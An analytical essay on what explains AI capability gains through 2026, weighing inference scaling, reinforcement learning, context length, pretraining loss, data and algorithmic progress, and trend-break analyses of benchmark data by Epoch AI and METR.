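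The high price of reaching a given score has tended to fall quickly. Once an expensive model has produced good reasoning, a developer can train a smaller model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Better software and chips lower the price of each token, and later models may need fewer tokens. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a similar trend across knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software benchmarks, with the price of a given score falling by a factor of five to ten each year.

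Falling prices weaken Ord's claim of a lasting burden more than the claim about where the gains come from. *The Price of Progress* also reports that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Distillation may not reduce how much reasoning a hard problem takes. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on tasks such as adding long lists of numbers. Doubling a model's size let it add lists about 1.6 times as long. But across the tasks, the larger models did not consistently need fewer tokens for a correct answer, so in this family at least, the savings come from cheaper tokens.

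The evidence for the slopes is also thin, consisting of a few points on one company's graphs of one kind of mathematics test. Epoch AI points to a small-scale comparison in which one reinforcement learning recipe had more than twice the slope of another. If a better recipe doubled the slope that Ord measured, reinforcement learning would gain as much as inference from the same proportional increase in compute, and the factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100. Labs had little reason to seek such savings while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training costs, so o1 and o3 may be a poor guide to later models. There is even less evidence for the split between gains from training and gains from longer thinking, which is based on a single pair of models whose relationship outsiders have to guess.

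Ryan Greenblatt questions what should count as inference scaling. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* points out that bigger jobs take more tokens, just as they take people more hours. Suppose a model does a one-hour job for $5 where a person would charge $100, and its successor does a ten-hour job for $50 where a person would charge $1,000. Spending per job has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the human price. Greenblatt would count the improvement as inference scaling only if that percentage rose, as it would if the ten-hour job cost $500. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came at a roughly constant percentage, with gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception. The post's graphs use invented data, so it offers a way to test Ord's view but does not yet provide a result.

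Ord has asked whether the costs of AI agents are also rising exponentially, and he expects ordinary benchmarks not to show this. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he says he would not be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising partly because of higher spending on inference, since a measure that ignores cost would barely reflect that spending.

### Tests on the models of 2026

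If models had improved only by thinking longer, an older model should catch up with a newer one when given the same token budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they compared three generations of Anthropic's Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Every model got the same tools and a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. Compaction began whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, and the models could submit many answers.

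The last column here shows how much a larger budget helps, dividing each average gain by the number of tenfold increases between the usual budget and the extended one.

| Benchmark | Budget, usual to extended | Average gain | Gain per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
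| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

TerminalBench scores look flat only because the extension was so small, and all six models were still improving at the limit. Average scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench did level off. None of the five benchmarks shows gains near the 30 points per step in Ord's AIME curves, but these budgets start much higher, so the steepest gains may already have passed. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous. A task counted as solved if any submission was right, and in half of the runs the models learned whether each answer was correct.

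Longer thinking alone is less able to explain the differences between model generations. With equal budgets, newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the study, including a set of hacking challenges. They also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench, and used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues found the rising ceiling that Ord's critics describe. The result also fits Ord's weaker claim that training helps by improving how models use long reasoning. The comparison can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of better pretraining, because both changed between generations.

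Other studies keep the model fixed and change only how much it thinks. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that mixes several kinds of reasoning, the models that benefited most from moving from the low to the high thinking setting gained 0.6 to 0.9 units on a logistic ability scale. In the simplest version of such a scale, this gain raises a 50% chance of a right answer to between 65% and 71%. The gain is about as large as the difference between two frontier models.

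The gains are smaller elsewhere. In *ReasonLab* (2026), switching reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4 on multiple-choice questions. Raising the reasoning limit eightfold after that added at most 2.1 points. At the medium setting, the models used only 7% to 20% of their limit, so they didn't need a higher one. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that thinking added a median of 4.5 points across 44 pairs of settings for openly available models, and used 3.7 times the energy on average.

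### What this does to the joint explanation

In Ord's view, the gains come mainly from longer reasoning, and the training matters mainly because it made that reasoning useful. This view gives less support to longer context windows as an explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's largest thinking allowance in Ho and Berg's data was 64,000 tokens, half of GPT-4 Turbo's window, so the gains Ord measured required longer outputs but no larger window than existing models already had. Ord also measured these gains on single questions rather than long agent tasks.

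Comparisons between labs need to control for the thinking budget. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* found that changing the output limit could change which of two models scored higher. A lab may therefore seem months behind partly because its model stopped thinking sooner, and a release that allows more tokens could close some of that gap without new training.

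## The case that better pretraining explains the gains

In both the joint explanation and Ord's account, the gains come from what labs do with a base model after pretraining. In a November 2026 article, Jakub Pachocki instead emphasizes the base model. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and argues that the pace at which labs train better compressors is the key to understanding how AI has advanced. On this view, reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning mostly make use of intelligence that pretraining has already created.

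Prediction and compression are equivalent because a compressor can store a token in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that the model gave it in advance, so more predictable tokens take less space. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to 1.31 bits per token and a loss of 0.76 to 1.10, so a million tokens would shrink to about 164 kilobytes with one model and 137 with the other. To save those 27 kilobytes, a model has to pick up regularities that are hard to find. It can learn grammar from almost any text, but to predict the next line of an unfamiliar program, it helps to know what the program is for. Pretraining rewards any such understanding without anyone having to name the skill or build a task for it.

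Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that runs the model as an agent) lets it apply what it knows.

The case that better pretraining explains recent progress requires evidence that base models improved and that the finished models' abilities rose with them. Showing that base models are indispensable is not enough, because they would be indispensable even if they had stayed the same since 2023, and the gains would then have to come from something else.

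### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Jared Kaplan's reply for Anthropic, adds the values for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
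|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

The last column is a geometric average, e raised to minus the loss. Small differences compound across tokens. Over a typical 100-token passage, the model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the actual text a probability e^((0.91 − 0.76) × 100) = e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as high as GPT-4 does.

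The loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly changed, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, has nearly the same loss, and infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The loss started falling again with GPT-5.3 and was below 0.8 by November 2026.

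OpenAI's first reasoning models arrived while its pretraining loss was flat, so a falling loss can't explain why they were better. The loss fell a long way in 2026, which makes pretraining a serious candidate for explaining that year's gains.

Pretraining could have improved in one way even if the loss stayed flat. OpenAI may have used better methods to reach GPT-4's loss with a smaller model. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so the lab could fit more reinforcement learning attempts and longer reasoning on the same chips. Better pretraining would then have contributed to the gains of 2024 and 2025 without lowering the loss. OpenAI's graph doesn't show whether this happened, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of each fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from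 better ones.

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also says that chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers, does not reduce perplexity. A lab could therefore teach a model to reason far better without changing its perplexity. This means flat perplexity isn't evidence of stagnation, and when perplexity does fall, the drop doesn't show how much of the total progress it accounts for.

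### Problems with the measurement

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample of code is small. All the models predict the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises every model's score, and the differences between scores are more reliable than the scores themselves. But a small sample of one company's code may still poorly reflect progress on other text.

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. One version of the criticism is that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on text in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested a related worry on 19 open-weight reasoning models. Their base models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture correlated strongly, and the choice among the three made little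 difference to the results. This counts against the criticism, though OpenAI's models may emphasise code more or less than the open ones do.

A change of tokenizer can also distort the comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split text with an older tokenizer than GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 225. If the old tokenizer splits it into 250 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If the new one splits it into 225 longer tokens, the loss per token is 1.00, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected change like this would hide real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make part of the flat stretch an illusion. Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters. Ivanov normalised the open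 models' losses to remove their dependence on the tokenizer.

### The break in February 2026

In METR's analysis, Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, plotted OpenAI's losses against the models' release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. They left one unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

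The ratio is less certain than the decimals suggest. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts it between roughly four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The later trend line is fitted to less than a year of releases, and the earlier one averages the large drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the near standstill that followed. OpenAI's loss had therefore fallen quickly before, so the standstill needs explaining as much as the acceleration does.

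gw describes two years of trouble with scaling up pretraining, which would explain both, and faults METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, internally named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the problems were solved, OpenAI could also do larger runs on chips it had been unable to use for them. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was enough time for at least one much larger run.

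On this account, the 2026 slope reflects catching up and should not last. Spread evenly over the 44 months between GPT-4's release and Pachocki's article, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 comes to about 0.04 a year, a quarter of the rate since February. The gains from pretraining would still be real, but they would be weak evidence of how fast pretraining methods were improving at the time.

If a general acceleration in research caused the break, other labs should show it too. Anthropic's data allow a rough check.

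### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki published the figures as part of a proposal for pacing AI development. Labs would adopt common limits based partly on loss, and no lab would cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied on 4 December 2026 with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has objections to basing limits on it.

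oaoage reports that each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, because the same improvement in a model can lower the loss by different amounts on different text.

In an update to its analysis, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. That fits gw's explanation well, because a lab that had never got stuck would have less to catch up on and its curve would bend less. Anthropic's smaller bend still needs explaining, and may reflect better methods, larger training runs or too few data points.

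Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 149 on the capability index. He also warns that labs can affect the loss through how they train the model and format the test. For example, the same model predicts a line of code better if the test includes the rest of the file first. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

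Labs would have a reason to exploit this if a limit were in force. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites a further point from Kaplan's reply that a limit on loss would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning despite its own alignment problems. No such limit applied when OpenAI and Anthropic trained the models plotted on their curves, so deliberate manipulation is an unlikely explanation of the past data. Accidental changes in training mix or test format are harder to rule out.

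### How closely capability follows loss

Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gives a rough estimate of how much a lower loss raises capability, because neither is a reasoning model. The loss fell by 0.028 between them, and the version of the capability index in Kaplan's article rose by 10 points, from 127 to 137. If further reductions in loss raised the index at the same rate, going from 0.876 to 0.80 would add another 27 points. The frontier has risen by about 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which uses a similar scale, so better pretraining alone would bring more than a year and a half of progress at that pace.

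GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI made that improvement in about seven months. At the usual pace, the index would rise by about 10 points in that time, so a rise of 27 should be easy to see. But Techkoll reports that METR finds no break at the corresponding time in either Epoch AI's index or METR's own, the METR Capability Index.

One pair of models is weak evidence for how many points a given fall in loss adds. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o and may also have had better post-training, in which case the lower loss accounts for fewer than 10 points. The effect of a given fall may also shrink as models improve. Still, the steady index counts against the view that loss drives capability directly.

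Three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation in a note of 5 December. They think models differ both in their base model's loss and in how well they use extra output tokens, and that the balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Both indexes let models write as much as they need, so both factors raise the score. The index could therefore have risen at a steady pace because models learned to use long reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and because the loss fell in 2026. The researchers present this as a possibility, and notes of this kind get less review than METR's reports. If they are right, the gains from reasoning must also have slowed at about the time pretraining recovered, which would need separate evidence.

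Ivanov comes closest to estimating pretraining's share. The 19 open-weight models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov fitted an equation of the form

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date,

where the loss is that of the base model and the date is that of the finished reasoning model. The term c gives the yearly rise for models whose base models predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The frontier of open reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (35% to 75%) remains when the loss stays fixed. The other 48%, or 6.4 points a year, is what goes with better base models.

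That would make pretraining responsible for about half of the progress among open models, far more than the flat part of OpenAI's curve suggests. The equation fits the data closely, with an R² of 0.90, but it describes a correlation. Developers with good base models probably also have more money and skill for post-training, so some of the gains from post-training would be attributed to lower loss. The equation could also understate pretraining's share, because better pretraining data may raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss, and that gain would be counted in the 52%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

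### What improved if compute did not

Training a larger model on more text lowers a base model's loss but takes more compute. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, rather than this kind of scaling, has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

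If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations take about 29,000 chips 100 days. That is a large run, but not an extraordinary one for a leading lab in 2026. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because labs find better methods by running experiments, and the compute for those experiments isn't counted in the final model's total.

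Researchers usually describe algorithmic progress with a simple product:

effective compute = actual compute × efficiency.

Ho and colleagues estimate, in the same paper that set out the capability index, that efficiency rises sixfold a year. At that rate, a lab can match last year's capability with a sixth of the compute, or use the same compute to achieve what would have taken six times as much a year earlier. After two years, 10²⁶ operations would achieve what 3.6 × 10²⁷ would have achieved at the start.

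Kaplan's remark about public estimates matters because outsiders infer efficiency from capability and estimated compute. If they think a model took five times as much compute as it did, its training looks five times less efficient than it was. Overestimating by the same factor every year would leave the growth rate unchanged. But if the overestimates have grown, algorithmic progress has been faster than outsiders think.

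But fast algorithmic progress can come from sources other than better pretraining. The capability index scores finished models, so any gain from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning also raises measured efficiency. Kaplan credits both algorithmic progress and reinforcement learning in the same article and sees no conflict between them. Estimating pretraining's share of the figure requires separating it from these other gains.

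### Five kinds of progress

Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sorts the improvements into five kinds. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models, and he invites corrections.

| Kind of progress | Examples | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture-of-experts, better normalisation and position encoding | Probably less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself |
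| Longer context windows | Smaller key-value stores, methods for extending short-context training | Very important, no estimate |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster attention code, less precise number formats | Perhaps 20-fold from a crude start, then a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, text from other models, filtering | Large effect on the best models, no firm estimate |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | Reinforcement learning, long reasoning, images, tools | Important, but not measurable this way |

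All of today's large language models use the transformer design. Byrnes combined published estimates to get his limit of tenfold for later changes to the core algorithm. Mixture-of-experts, which DeepSeek used for V3, is worth two- or threefold. Five other well-known changes together are worth less than 1.5-fold, and he allows another twofold for tricks that the studies left out. That makes at most 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9. Spread over the years since 2018, it is about 30% a year, far below sixfold.

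The table lists long context as a separate kind of algorithmic progress. Early transformers could in principle read text of any length, but beyond a fairly short length they needed so much memory that the chips sat mostly idle. A 2019 method called multi-query attention sharply cut the store of keys and values but somewhat reduced quality. Later designs recovered most of the quality while keeping the store small. Another technique, YaRN, extends the context window of a model trained mostly on short texts, so that it needs much less training at full length. Byrnes found no good way to quantify any of this. A high estimate of algorithmic progress may therefore include gains from long context and reinforcement learning, the two parts of the joint explanation, as well as from better pretraining.

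### The dispute over faster estimates

Byrnes was responding to faster estimates. Epoch AI had found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. In 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues' estimate of sixfold a year is higher than both and corresponds to halving every four and a half months.

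Byrnes argues that Epoch AI's figure partly reflects an effect of scale. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run. Suppose the transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A lab that adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute would seem to gain another tenfold in efficiency by 2025, or about 40% a year. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data has a similar effect.

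The tenfold gain in the example is real, in that an LSTM in 2025 would need ten times as much extra compute to keep up. Whether to credit the algorithm or the compute is a matter of convention, because neither would have produced the gain alone. Credit is similarly hard to divide between reinforcement learning and long context when they multiply each other's effects.

Byrnes disputes Amodei's figure of fourfold a year. Over seven years, that compounds to 4⁷, or about 16,000-fold, which he finds impossible to reconcile with a tenfold improvement in the core algorithm. He allows that the rate may have been lower in earlier years but thinks Amodei must still mean at least 3,000-fold. He suspects double counting. If a lab buys more chips and the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, engineering that restores the share to 60% looks like a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But anyone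 who counts the new chips at 60% has already included that gain under compute.

Kaplan's December statement makes the fast estimates harder to dismiss, since he can see Anthropic's actual compute and Byrnes could not, but it doesn't settle the argument about the core algorithm. Kaplan and Byrnes can both be right if most of the progress came from the other rows of the table, which for pretraining most likely means data.

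### Better data as the main improvement

Byrnes takes the case for data from Beren Millidge, who would split progress into compute, algorithms and data, and thinks data accounts for much of the progress people usually credit to algorithms. Millidge argues that a model of GPT-4's size trained on data like GPT-3's would have been much worse than GPT-4, but no lab released such a model, so people credit the difference to scale or clever research. Outsiders can examine Alibaba's Qwen3, whose architecture and training are close to those of Meta's much older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes to larger datasets that match the skills people test.

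Matching the training data to the tests makes the improvement narrower than it looks. Llama 2 may still be better than newer models at predicting obscure forum posts, but no benchmark measures that. Part of the apparent growth in intelligence may therefore be closer preparation for the tests, which raises the capability index more than it raises ability on unfamiliar work.

Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe (the architecture, optimiser and so on) and one public dataset, then trained models using combinations of the two. They couldn't compare the models by loss because the training data varied, so they tested them on ten fairly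 easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

At the largest budget tested, better data helped as much as 12.0 times the compute would have, and better recipes as much as 3.7 times. If the two effects multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data accounts for about two thirds of this on a logarithmic scale. The 3.7-fold gain from recipes is consistent with Byrnes's view that the core algorithm has improved slowly.

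A cost comparison by Byrnes gives a similar result. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a small model called nanochat now matches it for $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, the learning algorithm 5, optimisation 2.5 and data 8, which multiply to 600. He chose these numbers to show that his account could fit the total, so they are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

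Both comparisons use very small models. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Some improvements matter more at larger scale, as the transformer did, and a small experiment would miss them. Public datasets leave out the expert-written material that labs buy, so data could matter more at the frontier. The experiment also ends in 2025, before the break in OpenAI's loss.

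Data progress may also explain why capability and loss don't always move together. Byrnes expects better data to improve benchmark scores and practical usefulness, but probably not perplexity. For example, training on worked mathematics solutions can make a model much better at mathematics without improving its predictions of OpenAI's code. Some of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 could therefore have come from pretraining data even though the loss stayed flat. But this explanation means giving up loss as a measure of pretraining gains, and loss is what Pachocki offers as evidence for them.

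Better data also blurs the line between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because some of it can come from models that have thought for a long time. Suppose a lab uses reinforcement learning to produce a strong reasoning model, has it write millions of solutions to mathematics problems, and adds the correct ones to the data for its next base model. The new base model will be better at mathematics before it has had any reinforcement learning. Someone comparing the old and new base models would credit pretraining with the gain, although reinforcement learning made the solutions possible. Comparisons that use the same base model avoid this problem.

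## Whether progress sped up when the two factors arrived

If scaled reinforcement learning and longer context produced most of the recent gains, progress should have sped up when the labs adopted them. The start of scaled reinforcement learning is fairly clear, because OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Context windows grew in steps over a longer period. GPT-4 came in a version with 32,000 tokens in 2023, GPT-4 Turbo raised this to 128,000 that November, and Google offered Gemini 1.5 Pro with a million in the first half of 2024. A sharp change in late 2024 would therefore point to reinforcement learning more than to context length, unless the longer windows became useful only once reinforcement learning arrived.

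### A break in April 2024

Epoch AI first looked for a change in the pace of progress in data from December 2021 to December 2025. From 149 models, it kept the 17 that set a new record on the capability index and fitted two straight lines to their scores, joined at a bend. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose the one that left the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The fitted scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

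Two lines fit any data at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used two standard tests that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured two lines, with evidence ratios of 13.5 and 5.7. In 2,000 random resamples of the records, the first test favoured two lines 90% of the time and the second about 80%. The size and date of the speedup are much less certain. The 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI also did not compare the two lines with an exponential curve, on which progress speeds up continuously rather than from a particular date.

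Epoch AI found a later and smaller change in METR's time horizon, a 40% speedup in October 2024, a few weeks after the release of o1-preview. The index's bend came five months before that release, and even the latest date in the bend's interval, 19 August, is 24 days before it.

### Why the index bends before o1

Some models without long reasoning did improve that spring. The record on the index had barely moved for a year, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.3 for a new version of GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April 2024. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then raised it to 132.3 by 24 May. The longest horizon on METR's original tasks also rose, from about 9 minutes in November 2023 to 19 minutes in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model either. Better data, ordinary post-training or, in Gemini's case, a long window could each have contributed, but the scores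 don't separate their effects. The slow year before may also be partly noise, because GPT-4's index score has a confidence interval from 114.6 to 132.7.

Another possible explanation is the method, which fits two lines that have to meet and so cannot represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models raised the record by several points at once in late 2024, the best pair of joined lines would start climbing before the jump to be high enough after it. The table shows several ways of fitting the same 17 records, using the scores Epoch AI published, to check how much this matters. The last column is the sum of the squared differences between the fitted and actual scores, so lower is better.

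| Shape | Points a year before | Points a year after | Jump | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 10.9 | 10.9 | none | 237 |
| Bend on 8 April 2024 (Epoch AI's fit) | 8.3 | 15.5 | none | 138 |
| Bend on 12 September 2024 | 9.1 | 16.8 | none | 159 |
| Jump on 12 September 2024, same slope | 8.8 | 8.8 | 7 points | 161 |
| Jump and new slope on 12 September 2024 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 5 points | 133 |

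Moving the bend from April, where Epoch AI puts it, to o1-preview's release date keeps about four fifths of the improvement in fit over a single line. If the trend can also jump on that date, it fits slightly better than Epoch AI's version, with the same number of free parameters. The April date is therefore weak evidence that the speedup began before reasoning models did.

It is hard to tell from 17 scores what kind of change occurred. In the same figures, a single jump of 7 points, followed by progress at the old pace, fits about as well as a bend on the same day. The jump would be a one-time gain, as Nesov expects, whereas the bend would mean that each later year brings more progress than the years before o1. In the last row, the nine records from before o1 account for 123 of the remaining error of 133.

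### Testing curves on data they had not seen

Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 with more measures and a harder test. It used the capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index it built from several benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning coding tasks. It fitted eight curves of score against time to each measure.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
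|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | two of the above | A possible jump and a new pace |
| Joined lines | one line, or two that meet | At most one bend |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | A slight, gradual speedup |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | A speedup whose strength depends on p |
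| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | A pace that grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth without limit as t₀ approaches |

A flexible curve can match the past closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the capability index, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve missed the later scores. It then added the next score, refitted the curve and repeated the process. Its main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average miss over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways so that the result would not depend on counting records. One version included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions held in all four versions.

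Across three of the four measures combined, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On any one of these measures, several of the other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate or tell whether the speedup is still increasing.

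Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the reasoning-model explanation, but other changes could also account for them. In Epoch AI's earlier data, every record on the index since o1-preview has come from a reasoning model, and every record before it came from a model without long reasoning. Among record-setting models, then, splitting by model type is almost the same as splitting at September 2024. Anything else that began around then would produce the same pattern. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, labs scaled up inference compute, used more reinforcement learning in post-training and had models write out their reasoning. The result supports the joint explanation and Ord's about equally.

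### The measure that did not speed up

A single straight line best predicted progress on WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which would explain why progress there continued at the same pace.

The lack of a detected speedup on WeirdML is more informative about causes than another accelerating curve would be. If labs had simply built better base models, progress would probably have sped up on WeirdML too. Reinforcement learning would help mainly on tasks like those used in training, and a long context window would add little on WeirdML, where an agent gets five tries and cannot explore. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real speedup.

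The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These abilities therefore remain weak, but without scores for older models we can't tell how fast they are improving.

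The speedup may also be smaller in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from the capability index with figures OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, and internal research is messier than most software work. Still, the comparison suggests that progress elsewhere may not have sped up at the same time as progress on benchmarks.

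### How quickly the time horizon doubles

METR first estimated that the time horizon of models from 2019 to early 2025 doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The ranges in brackets are METR's confidence intervals.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
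| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time has therefore fallen from about seven months to about four, and perhaps to three. The three-month figure (89 days) is the least certain, because it depends on few models and METR gives no interval for it. METR's change of tasks also made the trend steeper, without any change in the models. On the new tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

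Part of the speedup came later than 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. If scaled reinforcement learning and larger training runs had worked that well, models might have reached an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Labs had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning by then without a very large jump, which counts against the strongest versions of claim (a) but not against a steady contribution.

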